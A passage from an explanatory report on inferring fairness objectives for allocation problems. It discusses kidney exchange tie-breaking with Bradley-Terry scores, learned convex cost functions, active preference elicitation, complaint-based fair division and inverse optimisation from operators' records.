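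The shortcut assumes that heavy drinking counts equally against everyone. In the scores estimated separately for each profile, which the simulations used, the factor for heavy drinking varies between 0.10 and 0.16 depending on the patient's age and health. The assumption is therefore rough but not unreasonable for these three attributes.

A more basic assumption is that people's choices fit a single ranking. Eight profiles have 28 pairwise percentages, and the model has to reproduce them with seven adjustable numbers. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) gives rock-paper-scissors as a case where this is impossible, because each option beats one other and loses to the third. Similarly, a majority could prefer patient a to b, b to c, and c to a if different attributes stand out in different pairs. The win rates in the table don't show whether such a loop exists, because the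 fitted scores reproduce them even when they don't reproduce the pairwise percentages. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) identifies exactly which preference patterns the model can represent.

### Breaking ties

Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between solutions with the same number of transplants. Their algorithm solves the integer program twice:

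1. It gives every transplant a weight of 1 and finds the largest possible number of transplants, Q.
2. It adds a constraint that the solution must include at least Q patients, replaces the equal weights with the patients' scores, and solves again.

In the example with three pairs, Q is 2. Suppose patient 1 is 30, drinks heavily and has no other health problems (a score of 0.103), while patient 3 is 70, rarely drinks and is otherwise healthy (0.070). Patient 2 gets a kidney in either solution, so the second stage picks the swap that includes patient 1, whose score is higher than patient 3's.

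Without the constraint, the program would maximise the total score. The seven lower scores in the table add up to 0.48, which is less than the score of a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank, so the program would save that one patient and let seven people, one with each of the lower profiles, go without a transplant. Participants had only chosen between one patient and another, and Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to use their answers to decide between different numbers of patients. Their algorithm always chooses a cycle of three over a cycle of two, whoever the patients are.

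Many kidney exchange programmes rank their objectives and optimise them in turn, holding each at its best value while optimising the next. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) describes one that first finds the maximum number of transplants and then considers how the exchanges are structured. A later stage could use weights from a survey. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Strategies to Advance Kidney Exchange Programs*, the additional criteria may currently include waiting time, fairness between blood groups and priority for patients who are hard to match, but many large exchanges do not publish full descriptions of their algorithms.

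Putting the number of transplants first is itself a moral choice, and no participant voted for it. The same objective put all ten clinics in the North. It is easier to defend here because each transplant helps one identifiable person, and Freedman and colleagues were open about having made the choice themselves.

### What the weights changed

To see what difference the scores made, Freedman and colleagues simulated an exchange modelled where possible on the American one. Pairs arrived and left each day, and the algorithm matched those who remained. Half of the planned transplants then fell through, as many real ones do when a late test shows a problem or a surgeon declines the organ. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times over five simulated years.

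Both algorithms matched about 61.7% of pairs overall, so prioritising patients had almost no effect on the total number of transplants. The tie-breaking rule did not guarantee this, because today's matches affect who is left in the pool tomorrow. Prioritising did change who received the transplants. The standard algorithm matched about 62% of patients with each profile, but with the scores, patients with the top profile found a match nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one.

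Almost all of this difference fell on pairs that were already hard to match. Patients with blood type O can only receive a kidney from a type O donor, and donors with type AB can only give to type AB patients, so pairs with such a patient or donor have few options. Among these pairs, a high score substantially raised the chance of a match and a low score substantially reduced it. Other pairs did about equally well under both algorithms. The new weights would therefore make little difference to a 70-year-old heavy drinker with an easily matched blood type, but they would substantially reduce the chance of a match for one with type O, who was already hard to match.

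Freedman and colleagues then tested how much the sizes of the scores mattered. They kept the order of the profiles but replaced the scores with weights that fell in steps of 0.001, from 1 for the top profile to 0.993 for the last. The results barely changed, and other weights in the same order also made little difference.

This is reassuring because nobody has to defend the exact numbers. It also makes the statistical model seem somewhat unnecessary in this case, since just counting wins would have given the same order.

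The sizes of the weights could still matter in principle. Suppose two solutions are identical except that one saves patients with the top and bottom profiles, and the other saves two patients with the second-best profile. The first solution ranks higher under the original scores (1.003 to 0.473), but the second ranks higher under the evenly spaced weights (1.998 to 1.993). Presumably, such cases were rare in the simulation or mostly cancelled out, and tied solutions usually differed by one patient replacing another. Such cases might be more common in an exchange with different patients or more attributes.

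### Turning a majority into a rule

The scores of patients 1 and 3 in the example, 0.103 and 0.070, imply that about 60% of people would choose patient 1. But the algorithm chooses patient 1 every time this tie arises, so patients like patient 3 always lose it, even though about 40% of people would have chosen them.

Freedman (2020) tried to correct this in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, a follow-up using the same survey data. The follow-up estimated how the weight on each attribute varies across the population instead of using one fixed set of scores. Whenever a new pair joins the pool, the algorithm draws a random set of weights from that distribution and uses it to value the patients that the pair's donor could give to. Most draws favour young, healthy patients, but some don't, so patients with unpopular profiles win some of the ties.

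All the methods again matched about 62% of patients. Freedman judged them by the average rank of the matched patients, from 1 (the most preferred profile) to 8, according to the randomly drawn preferences. The median was 3.24 for the new method, 3.66 for fixed scores and 4.06 for equal weights. The comparison slightly favors the new method, because it was graded on the same preferences it was meant to satisfy. Still, it shows that an exchange can reflect minority views without reducing the number of transplants.

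A lottery could go further and ignore the profiles. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* studies lotteries over whole solutions and measures fairness by each patient-donor pair's probability of being included. Patients 1 and 3 could then each have a one in two chance. That would suit people who think strangers' opinions of their drinking should not affect their chance of a kidney. Survey participants could not express this view because they had to pick one of the two patients every time.

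### What a score measures

The top profile, a healthy 30-year-old, has a score more than four times that of the second, a 30-year-old with skin cancer in remission. The ratio means only that the model predicts about 81% of people would choose the first patient over the second. Freedman and colleagues explicitly reject the interpretation that saving the first patient is four times as important.

The share of people who prefer one option to another may not reflect how much the difference matters. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) makes this argument about training language models, where developers also use the Bradley-Terry model to turn people's choices between answers into rewards. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct health information to dangerously wrong advice. The model treats the two improvements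 as equally large because people choose them equally often.

The same could happen with kidneys. Suppose two patients are alike except that one has waited a day longer. If almost everybody uses that day to break the tie, the model will assign a huge ratio between the two patients' scores, perhaps larger than the ratio between the scores of a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old, even though few people would think that one day of waiting matters more than 40 years of age.

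Percentages also hide where the disagreement lies. If 60% choose patient 1, it may be that three in five people are firmly convinced and the rest just as firmly opposed, or that everyone finds the case nearly balanced. Each participant in the kidney survey judged each pair only once, so the data cannot separate these possibilities. (People do sometimes change their answers when they see the same pair again, as *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found.)

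Whitfill and Slocum prove more generally that no method that uses only which option people prefer can always find the best overall outcome when improvements in one place have to be traded against improvements in another. The earlier choice between saving the top and bottom profiles and saving two patients with the second-best profile is a small example, since people who all rank the profiles the same way could still disagree about which pair to save.

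### Asking how much

The obvious remedy is to ask people how strongly they prefer one option. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgements from five people about what they would pay for the better of two chatbot answers. Giving an amount took participants only 6 to 10% longer than choosing. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less error than a model trained on choices alone. Some of that advantage is unsurprising, because the first model was trained on the same kind of answer it was tested on. The payments were also hypothetical. Money also seems a poor unit for allocating kidneys, since many people would object to pricing one patient's claim over another's.

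Health economists use a more suitable unit, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in full health. In *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting*, respondents compare QALY gains for different people until researchers find the point where they are indifferent. If they consider giving 10 QALYs to one person and giving 4 to someone with worse expected lifetime health equally good, each QALY for the second person has a weight of 10/4, or 2.5. Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this weight means "two and a half times as important", at least for gains of about that size. However, the questions are harder, and probably few people could answer them in 15 seconds.

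When the US transplant network began designing a points system for kidneys from deceased donors, it asked people to compare pairs of patients and rate how much more one should count than the other. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part, using the 1 to 9 scale that the network had already used for lungs. In one pair, one patient could no longer have dialysis and the other had waited 10 to 15 years. Overall, medical urgency received the most weight and being close to the donor hospital received the least.

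A rating scale only partly solves the problem. Whitfill and Slocum object that the numbers on ordinary rating scales are not real quantities, so a 5 need not mean five times as much as a 1, and the same doubt applies here. Participants also struggled to consider the attributes separately. When asked to compare a child with an adult whose transplant was likely to last, some commented that a child's transplant would probably last too. A participant who chose the child could therefore have been favoring youth, long survival or both.

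These difficulties matter more for a points system than for kidney exchange. Freedman and colleagues needed little more than a ranking, because the number of transplants was already fixed and the weights only broke ties. A composite score like the one used for lungs adds points for urgency, survival and distance, so the size of each weight can change who comes first.

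## How can choices between whole allocations produce a cost function for a solver?

An objective that adds up scores for individual patients, as in the kidney exchange, cannot represent concerns about the allocation as a whole, such as one hospital being overcrowded while another is half empty. Researchers can identify such concerns by asking people to compare whole allocations, and then fit a cost function (an objective that the software minimises) to the answers. However, each question is harder to answer.

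### What a choice between two people leaves out

Suppose the health authority has one free appointment today and one tomorrow, and each could go to a patient from North or South. The dispatcher cares only about giving the two districts equal shares. If tomorrow's appointment will go to North, today's should go to South, and vice versa. If a researcher asks only about today's appointment, the dispatcher has equally strong reasons for either choice, so the researcher learns nothing from the answer about the wish for equal shares.

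Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such concerns inseparable, because what they imply for one case depends on what happens in the others. Proportionality, egalitarianism and equal treatment are all inseparable. They prove that the most strongly inseparable concerns cannot be detected from case-by-case answers, however many are collected, even if the researcher suspected from the start that such a concern existed.

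Comparing whole allocations recovers part of what is lost. A question about this week's ten clinics shows the totals for both districts, so the answer can reflect how evenly care is spread. An answer about a hospital plan can also reflect crowding. But each question covers only one week, so someone who thinks the districts should take turns would have to compare policies, meaning rules that cover every week, to express that view.

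People also find it harder to compare two allocations than two patients. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025) had people in Israel give their ideal division of a national or city budget among three to five departments, then choose between pairs of budgets. Two of the pairs included the participant's own ideal budget as an attention check. The paper's abstract and main text give different totals, but by either count more than a third of the responses failed at least one check. Some of these failures were probably due to carelessness, since the participants were paid members of an internet panel. But each option had at most five numbers, and a realistic hospital plan can have hundreds.

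### Fitting a cost to the answers

Masti and colleagues tested their method on an example planning problem from the software company Gurobi. Nine counties have COVID-19 patients, and 23 facilities can take them. Of the problem's 216 variables, 207 represent how many patients go from each county to each facility, and the other nine represent whether to open each temporary facility. The original objective adds up travel costs and a fixed cost for every temporary facility opened. The constraints require that every patient has a place and that no facility exceeds its capacity.

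The first step is to generate plans worth comparing. Plans made of random numbers would nearly always break a constraint, so Masti and colleagues start from the cheapest plan, pick a random point near it, and add a penalty to the objective for distance from that point. The solver then returns a plan that meets every constraint but differs slightly from the cheapest one. Repeating this gives a varied set of workable plans.

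A person then sees two of these plans for the same situation and says which is better. They may also see each plan's cost under the original objective.

The third step is to look for a cost function f that gives the preferred plan the lower cost. Masti and colleagues measure how far f is from doing so with a hinge ranking loss. If the person preferred plan A to plan B, the loss for that answer is

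max(0, f(A) − f(B) + δ)

where δ is a margin, a positive number that the designer picks. Suppose δ is 1. If f gives A a cost of 3 and B a cost of 5, the loss is zero, because the order is right with room to spare. With costs of 4.5 and 5 the order is right but the gap is too small, and the loss is 0.5. With costs of 6 and 5 the order is wrong, and the loss is 2. Training adjusts f to make the total loss over all the answers as small as possible. Without the margin, a formula that gave every plan the same cost would have a loss of zero and be useless. If people contradict themselves, no f can bring the loss to zero, and training settles for a compromise.

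Unlike the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns a probability to each answer, the hinge loss penalizes only pairs that are in the wrong order or separated by too small a gap.

### Why the cost has to be convex

A neural network could learn almost any f from enough answers, but a solver then has to find the plan that minimises it. Masti and colleagues therefore restrict f to one shape, a convex quadratic:

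f(u) = ½ uᵀHu + qᵀu

The decision u is now a list of variables, q is a list with one number for each variable, and H is a square table with one number for each pair. The neural network computes H and q from the situation, so the cost can change with circumstances.

The network produces another table, S, which is multiplied by its own transpose to give H (H = SSᵀ). This makes uᵀHu a sum of squared weighted totals of the variables. One of those totals might be the number of patients at a particular hospital. Squaring it means that going from 100 patients to 200 adds three times as much cost as going from none to 100, which describes crowding reasonably well. Another total might be the difference between two hospitals' loads, whose square penalises imbalance. A plain sum of scores for individual patients cannot represent crowding or imbalance.

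Because squares are never negative, f is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or runs straight in every direction. If no small change to a plan lowers a convex cost, no large change will either, so a solver can make small improvements until none remain, and the plan it reaches will have the lowest possible cost. If the cost were not convex, the solver could stop at a plan even though a very different one had a lower cost.

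The yes-or-no decisions about temporary facilities make this more important. Solvers usually handle such decisions by first allowing fractions, such as opening 0.4 of a facility, and using the result to rule out whole groups of plans. Each of those steps is a quick calculation if the cost is a convex quadratic. Masti and colleagues considered a network that can learn more general convex cost functions, but rejected it because solvers that combine such functions with yes-or-no decisions are rare and often unreliable.

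Convexity also limits the preferences that f can represent. Suppose a district needs at least seven clinics to run a night service, so a resident prefers a split of seven and three, either way round, to five in each district. No convex f can represent this preference, because under a convex f a compromise never has a higher cost than both of the plans it lies between.

### Compressing the problem and putting it back

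With 216 variables, H has 46,656 entries, far too many to learn from a few hundred answers. Masti and colleagues reduce the number with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the sampled plans vary most. If the plans mostly differ in how many patients go to temporary facilities, for example, that becomes one direction. They kept 30 directions, so the network has to learn a table of only 900 entries.

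After training, a short calculation converts the cost function back into the original 216 variables. The solver then minimises this function under the original constraints, so even a badly wrong cost function won't leave a patient unplaced or overfill a hospital.

However, the compression also makes the learned cost flat in any direction outside the 30, so the solver can move patients around in those directions without changing the cost. The sampled plans were all close to the cheapest one, so the learned cost is an extrapolation anywhere else. The constraints guarantee that the final plan is possible, but it may be quite unlike any plan that people judged.

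### The test on a simulated user

The simulated user was a formula. It summarised each plan by five features, such as the load on the temporary facilities and the largest number of patients going from one county to one facility, and put them through the Rosenbrock function, which engineers use to test optimisation software because its lowest point lies in a long curved valley. The simulated user preferred the plan with the lower total of this score and the original cost. (One of the five features was the overall demand served, which the constraints keep the same in every plan.)

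Masti and colleagues varied the number of comparisons and randomly reversed some answers to imitate mistakes. They then solved the problem in 52 situations and counted a win whenever the plan from the learned cost had a lower total than the plan from the original objective. The table gives the average number of wins over seven runs.

| Comparisons | No answers reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
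|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 18.7 |
| 896 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 39.6 |
| 1,344 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 41.4 | 47.1 |

With accurate answers, even the smallest set of comparisons won in nearly every situation. With 30% of the answers reversed, it won in only 18.7. More data usually helped, but with 20% of the answers reversed, the largest set did worst. That set also did better with 30% reversed than with 20%. There is no obvious reason for either result, and with only seven runs, both could be chance.

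The steps therefore work together, and a convex quadratic can approximate a more complicated preference well enough to be useful. This falls well short of showing that the method makes allocations fairer. Nothing in the Rosenbrock function represents fairness. The same formula was used to generate the simulated user's answers and to judge the resulting plans, and any improvement in the total, however small, counted as a win over a baseline plan that ignored the user's score.

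The reversed answers are also easy errors to handle, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. A dispatcher who always favoured one hospital would give consistent answers, and the learned cost function would reproduce the favouritism. That function would still pass a test that defined success by the same dispatcher's preferences.

In both configurations that Masti and colleagues plotted, the new plans scored better with the simulated user but had a higher cost under the original objective. The increase was smaller with more data and no reversed answers. Some increase was almost inevitable, since the original plan by definition has the lowest cost under that objective. These results contradict the paper's conclusion that the learned objectives can improve perceived fairness "without compromising nominal efficiency". An acceptable plan may well justify a higher cost, but someone has to decide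 how much higher.

### Whether real preferences have this shape

The budget polls in Israel give some evidence on whether a convex quadratic cost fits real people's preferences. Amster and colleagues asked 84 participants to choose between a random budget and one on the straight line between it and their ideal budget. Of these, 63 chose the budget closer to their ideal at least 90% of the time. Any convex cost with its single lowest point at the ideal predicts this choice, so convexity looks like a fair approximation for most of those who passed the attention checks.

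The assumption that the cost is quadratic looks less well supported. A quadratic cost is symmetric around its lowest point, so giving a department 10% too much, at the expense of another, is exactly as bad as the opposite change. Many participants judged increases and decreases differently. They also cared more about some departments than others, which a quadratic can handle by weighting the departments differently. None of the five standard formulas that Amster and colleagues compared fitted most people's choices, including straight-line distance from the ideal, which ranks budgets the same way as the simplest convex quadratic. The test was severe, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs of budgets on which the formulas disagreed.

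### Choosing the next question

At the kidney survey's pace of about 15 seconds per choice, 448 comparisons would take nearly two hours and 1,344 more than five and a half. Few dam managers or hospital directors would agree to spend that long. Masti and colleagues picked their pairs at random, and selecting pairs more carefully can considerably reduce the number needed.

In the clinic example, suppose a resident's cost is a convex quadratic in n, the number of clinics in North, with its lowest point somewhere between 0 and 10. Because the curve is symmetric, the resident always prefers the plan closer to the lowest point. Asking the resident to choose between nine and ten clinics reveals little, since a preference for nine only shows that the lowest point is below 9.5. Asking about four or six halves the range. If the answer is six, the next question should be about seven or eight, which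 halves it again. After seven such questions, the range is less than a tenth of a clinic wide. Choosing each question based on the earlier answers is called active elicitation.

With many criteria there is no simple midpoint. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) presents a method based on the idea that some uncertainty may not matter. They wanted to help the Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority choose a policy for allocating housing. More than 66,000 people in the area were homeless on any given night, and 22,769 housing units had become available over the past year. They used records of 22,165 people to estimate what 25 possible policies would achieve, and described each policy by 17 attributes. These included the proportion of people still housed after a year, the same figure for each race, gender and age group, and how simple the policy was. Comparing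 whole policies let policy-makers see differences between groups that no single housing decision would reveal.

The method assumes that a policy-maker values a policy by a weighted sum of its attributes. It keeps track of every set of weights that fits the answers so far, with some allowance for mistakes. For each possible question, it works out which policy it would recommend after each possible answer, and how far, at worst, that policy could fall short of the person's favourite given the weights still possible. This shortfall is called regret. The method asks the question with the smallest worst-case regret across the possible answers. It doesn't need to find out which set of weights is right if every remaining set favours the same policy.

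In simulations, one well-chosen question reduced the worst-case regret more than ten random questions did on average. When each question could depend on the previous answers, seven questions were enough to consistently find the best of the 25 policies, provided the simulated policy-makers never contradicted themselves. If they did, the recommended policy could rank as low as sixth. Vayanos and colleagues had not yet put the questions to real policy-makers. The USC Center for AI in Society describes the aim in *Preference Elicitation for Decision Making Assistance in Social Work-Related Interventions* as learning how much efficiency stakeholders would sacrifice for fairness and transparency.

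Some of the same researchers then tried the method on real people in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, 2023). They used British data from spring and summer 2020 to simulate 25 policies that prioritised COVID-19 patients for critical care beds by age and days of waiting. These policies make 300 possible pairs. Each of 193 participants answered ten questions that the method had chosen and ten random ones, in either order, with arithmetic puzzles in between. Each set of answers led to a recommended policy, and participants finally chose between their two recommendations.

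Of the 155 participants who preferred one policy, 94 chose the one based on the selected questions and 61 chose the one based on the random questions. The advantage is real but modest. Unlike in the simulations, the participants themselves decided which policy was better. Johnston and colleagues note that the final question compares only two policies, so it cannot show that either was a participant's favourite.

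The participants may not have thought very hard about their choices. Each policy came with 14 figures, such as survival rates and chances of getting a bed for six age groups, so each comparison involved 28 numbers. The whole questionnaire, including the puzzles, took six and a half minutes on average, or less than 20 seconds per comparison. About half of the participants said they worked in healthcare.

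### When there are too many allocations to list

Both of those studies started from a list of 25 policies. A hospital plan or a delivery route has far too many possible versions to list, and earlier methods solved a new optimisation problem for each question. Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization*, instead generate 10,000 rough solutions in advance and pick every question from them. For routes with 20 stops, this cut the time to pick a question to 0.004 seconds, from 52 seconds with an earlier method.

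They also learn a weighted sum, in this case of distance, duration, fuel, the driver's familiarity with the roads, and a penalty for missed stops. To decide what to ask, they fit 25 sets of weights to the same answers from different random starting points. If the 25 sets disagree about how good a route is, the answers so far have not settled the matter, and asking about that route should be informative. The method scores each solution as

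(1 − γ) × average value + γ × disagreement

and sets γ to 1/t at question t. The first question depends only on disagreement, and later ones increasingly favour routes that the person will probably like. The two routes in a question come from different clusters of the pool, because otherwise they are nearly always too similar. Without the clusters, the share of simulated users who were satisfied with their final route fell from 100% to 40%.

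On a routing problem with ten stops, the method needed 20 questions to bring the average regret below 10%, while the earlier method needed 66. On a second task, choosing the parts of a computer, the method needed 50 questions and the earlier one 51, but the newer method's final recommendations were much better. All users were simulated, and neither task involved fairness.

Defresne and colleagues needed 20 questions to learn five weights for criteria that somebody had already named and measured. Masti and colleagues needed 448 to learn hundreds of numbers, because they did not assume that anyone could name the criteria. A designer who can list what matters, as the Los Angeles researchers did, needs only a short questionnaire. But if people care about something that isn't on the list, no choice of questions will reveal it.

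It also matters which answers people are allowed to give. Defresne and colleagues let users say that they are indifferent, but then discard the answer and ask another question. Flanigan and Si argue that this wastes information. In their simulations, using reports of indecision substantially reduced the number of questions, because such reports show that two options are nearly balanced. They also propose letting people distinguish indifference, where neither option has much in its favour, from conflict, where both have a strong claim. Amster and colleagues deliberately forced a choice so that participants could not avoid the effort of deciding by calling every pair equal.

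### Learning from complaints

People can also give feedback without answering comparison questions. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (Liu, Kempe and Micha, 2026) presents an algorithm that proposes a complete allocation and waits for someone to object. In the paper's example, several research groups share a laboratory. The groups may find it hard to describe their preferences over every combination of time slots, but at the end of a week they can say whether the schedule was unfair.

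The standard of fairness is envy-freeness up to one item. A group has a valid complaint if it prefers another group's slots to its own, and would still prefer them no matter which one of them was removed. Suppose one group gets Monday and Tuesday, and another gets Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If the first group valued all days equally, it would have no valid complaint, because removing one day would leave the other group with two as well. If it does have a valid complaint, it must value Monday and Tuesday together less than any two of the other three days.

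The algorithm keeps a region of possible values for each group and uses a point in the middle as its current guess. It proposes an allocation that would be fair if the guesses were right. A complaint proves that the guess for that group was wrong, so the algorithm removes part of the group's region, much as an answer about four or six clinics halves the range. Giving an item to whoever complains does not work, because the allocations can repeat in a cycle.

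Liu and colleagues prove that if each group's value for a set of slots is the sum of its values for the individual slots, the number of rounds grows only polynomially with the numbers of groups and slots. This holds even if the algorithm receives only one complaint per round, and that complaint is the least helpful one. If the algorithm is told only that the allocation is unfair, and not who envies whom, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of groups.

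These results are theorems, and Liu and colleagues did not run the algorithm with real groups. The approach is also narrower than the others, since the designer chooses the standard of fairness in advance and the algorithm learns only what each group values. It suits decisions that are repeated every week and do little harm when they go wrong, because people have to live with each unfair allocation before they can report it. That is tolerable for laboratory time but not for critical care beds. The process also stops when the complaints stop, so it can end with an unfair schedule if the group with the worst slots doesn't notice or speak up.

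## Can the objective be inferred from decisions that operators have already made?

Paired comparisons take up people's time, and complaints arrive only after an allocation has gone wrong. Many authorities already have years of recorded decisions, and researchers can try to infer the objective from them. Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), in *Inverse Optimization*, describe this as the reverse of ordinary optimisation. Inverse optimisation starts from the decisions and finds an objective, constraints, or both, that would make them optimal or nearly optimal.

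Such an objective nearly always exists. The trouble is that there are usually several, and they can recommend very different things once conditions change.

### Three explanations for seven clinics

Suppose the health authority's dispatcher regularly sends seven of the ten mobile clinics to North, where a clinic treats 30 patients a day, and three to South, where it treats 20. An analyst guesses that the dispatcher is maximising

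w log(30n) + (1 − w) log(20(10 − n))

where n is the number of clinics in North and w is the weight on North, between 0 and 1. With w = 0.5 this is proportional fairness, which splits the clinics evenly. In general the best n is 10w, so seven clinics imply that w = 0.7. On this reading, the dispatcher favours North.

Another analyst assumes that the dispatcher weights the districts equally and has an aversion to inequality, measured by the parameter α in alpha-fairness. Under that objective, the ratio of patients treated in North to those treated in South should equal 1.5 to the power 1/α. Seven clinics treat 210 patients in North and three treat 60 in South, a ratio of 3.5, which gives an α of about 0.32. This explanation fits the records just as well without assuming favouritism.

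Alternatively, the dispatcher might only want to treat as many people as possible, while following a rule that South must have at least three clinics. That also explains the seven clinics, mostly through the constraint.

All three explanations predict seven clinics on every ordinary day, so the objective cannot be identified from these data, and another thousand days of records would not help. Now suppose new equipment lets a clinic in South treat 40 patients a day instead of 20.

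| Explanation for the seven clinics | Clinics in North after the change | Patients in North | Patients in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| North has a weight of 0.7 | 7 | 210 | 120 |
| Equal weights, α of about 0.32 | 3.5 | 106 | 258 |
| Largest total, at least three clinics in South | 0 | 0 | 400 |

Software that had learned any of these objectives would have made the same decisions as the dispatcher until the equipment arrived. After that, it might withdraw every clinic from North or leave the allocation unchanged, depending on which explanation of those decisions the analyst had assumed.

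An objective that gives every allocation the same score would also fit the decisions, but analysts can rule it out by requiring, for example, that the weights add up to one. Such requirements don't rule out the three explanations in the table, because each describes something a dispatcher could reasonably want.

### Inferring weights from real plans

Operators make imperfect decisions, so a practical method has to tolerate some that no sensible objective would recommend. In *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization*, Dixit, Gupta and colleagues (2026) applied such a method to 70 production plans from a Dow chemical plant that makes eight products in a fixed order. The planners decide how long to make each product before switching to the next. This problem has the same structure as allocating care or housing, with known constraints and an objective that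 exists only in the planners' heads.

Dixit and colleagues first interviewed a planner and listed seven things the planners might care about. These were the cost of holding stock, four penalties for having too much or too little stock at the start or end of a production run, consistent cycle lengths, and avoiding gaps in production. They assumed the objective was a weighted sum of the seven.

To test a set of weights, the method measures how far each real plan falls short of the best plan possible under those weights. In the clinic example, sending seven clinics North has a shortfall of zero if w is 0.7 and a positive shortfall for any other w. The method looks for the weights that minimize the total shortfall over all the plans. It starts with a few alternative plans, finds weights under which the real plans compare well with them, then uses a solver to find plans that would do even better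 under those weights. It adds these to the alternatives and repeats. In effect, the method treats each real plan as the preferred option in a long series of paired comparisons, without anyone having to make those comparisons.

Dixit and colleagues could train the model on just 50 plans because they had written out all the constraints and only had to learn the weights. On the remaining 20 plans, the model with seven criteria predicted stock levels better than one that considered only the cost of holding stock. Holding cost is the only one of the seven criteria with a readily available price, and its inferred weight was zero.

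Dixit and colleagues then turned the weights into 11 hypotheses about how the planners think and put them to an expert planner, who confirmed nine and rejected two. The planner agreed, for instance, that nobody calculates holding costs and that running short is worse than having too much. This is weaker evidence than a blind test because people can easily agree with a plausible account of their own work, but the two rejections suggest that the planner was not agreeing only out of politeness.

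One rejected hypothesis was that planners carefully balance gaps in production against stock levels. The planner said that they almost never leave the plant idle on purpose. But the records contained a few short gaps, and Dixit and colleagues do not know what caused them. The method had to explain those gaps as choices, so it gave too little weight to avoiding them. Something similar would happen if a closed bridge kept the dispatcher's clinics out of South for a month and nobody recorded the closure.

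The other rejected hypothesis was that stock at the end of a run matters more than stock at the start. When Dixit and colleagues let the weights differ between earlier and later parts of each plan, the order of importance reversed, which matched the planner's view. The original model was too simple and had led to a confident but wrong conclusion about what the planners valued, and the error was found only through a conversation.

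### Who benefits, and who has priority

A decision to help one person before another may mean that the decision-maker values the first person more, or only that the first person would benefit more. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separates these explanations by estimating the benefits first.

Suppose a programme has one grant, which would improve household A's situation by three units or household B's by one. If A gets the grant, A's weight could be anything above a third of B's, so the choice does not show that the programme favours A. If B gets it, B's weight must be more than three times A's. A ranking of thousands of households produces many such inequalities. Björkegren and colleagues look for the weights that fit them best, allowing for some errors in the ranking.

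The method has been applied to PROGRESA, a large Mexican anti-poverty programme that affected households' consumption, children's health and school attendance. Indigenous households were more likely to rank high, but they also benefited much more. Their ranking therefore does not imply that the programme gave them extra weight, and if anything it is consistent with a lower weight than for other households. An analyst who had looked only at who received help would have concluded that the programme gave Indigenous households extra weight. The ranking is consistent with extra weight on poorer, larger and less educated households.

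This resolves some of the ambiguity in the clinic example, but it needs information that allocation records do not contain. Somebody has to estimate what the programme does for different households, ideally from a randomised trial. The full method also needs some characteristics that affect how much a household benefits but have no bearing on how much it should count. Choosing those characteristics is partly a judgement about values, so the analyst has to settle part of the question before using the data to infer the rest.

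### Decisions that affect later decisions

Unlike a dispatcher, who can start afresh each morning, a dam operator who releases water today has less tomorrow. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an objective from sequences of linked decisions like these. It assumes that the operator observes the current state (for a dam, mainly the water level) and takes an action (a release), which leads to a new state that depends partly on chance. The objective is called a reward, and the operator is assumed to try to maximise its total over time, usually giving later rewards less weight. Dixit and colleagues note that this approach suits problems whose underlying process is hard to model in detail, such as flying a helicopter in varying weather.

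Most methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are measurable things the operator may care about, such as flood risk and unmet demand for water at a dam. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and its feature expectations are the average discounted totals of each feature under that policy. A common approach is to search for weights whose best policy has the same feature expectations as the expert's policy. If the expert's reward is a weighted sum of those features, two policies with equal feature expectations are equally good by the expert's standards, whatever the weights are. Matching is therefore a safe way to imitate an expert under the same conditions, but it doesn't guarantee that the weights are right.

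Lake Como, in northern Italy, has had a dam since 1946, and its operator has to balance irrigation against flood risk. Farmers downstream want the lake to store melted snow until summer, when their crops need it, but storing water raises the lake and can flood the city of Como, which is at the lowest point of the shoreline. Researchers used daily records of lake levels, inflows and releases from 1946 to 2010 to infer how the operator had weighted floods, unmet demand for water, and drought.

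They could not let an algorithm learn by trial and error on a real lake, so they used a method that needs only the records. It first fits a statistical model that predicts each of the operator's releases from the lake's level, the previous day's inflow, the day's demand and the last two releases. If the operator was already doing as well as possible, no small adjustment to this behaviour would improve the weighted total. The method therefore looks for the weights under which small adjustments improve the total as little as possible.

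Over the whole period, the weights were 0.47 for floods, 0.34 for water demand and 0.19 for drought. A separate calculation of the best achievable trade-offs gave these weights some support. The operator's record was close to efficient, with few floods but large shortfalls in water supply, as expected from someone who worried most about floods.

### Changing aims and several operators

Few operators keep the same priorities for 65 years, so the researchers treated each year as one sequence and searched for the best division of the record into consecutive periods, each with its own weights. They settled on five. From 1960 to 1988, water demand had the largest weight, at 0.47. From 1989 to 2002, floods had a weight of 0.94. From 2003, drought had a weight of 0.59, water demand 0.41 and floods zero.

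The lake's history fits these results quite well. In 1987 the lake reached its highest recorded level, and more floods followed. Severe droughts came in 2003, 2005 and 2006. But the researchers chose five periods partly because they could interpret them, and they admit that the 1989 change comes oddly late for a flood in 1987. They also warn that badly designed features tend to put all the weight in one place.

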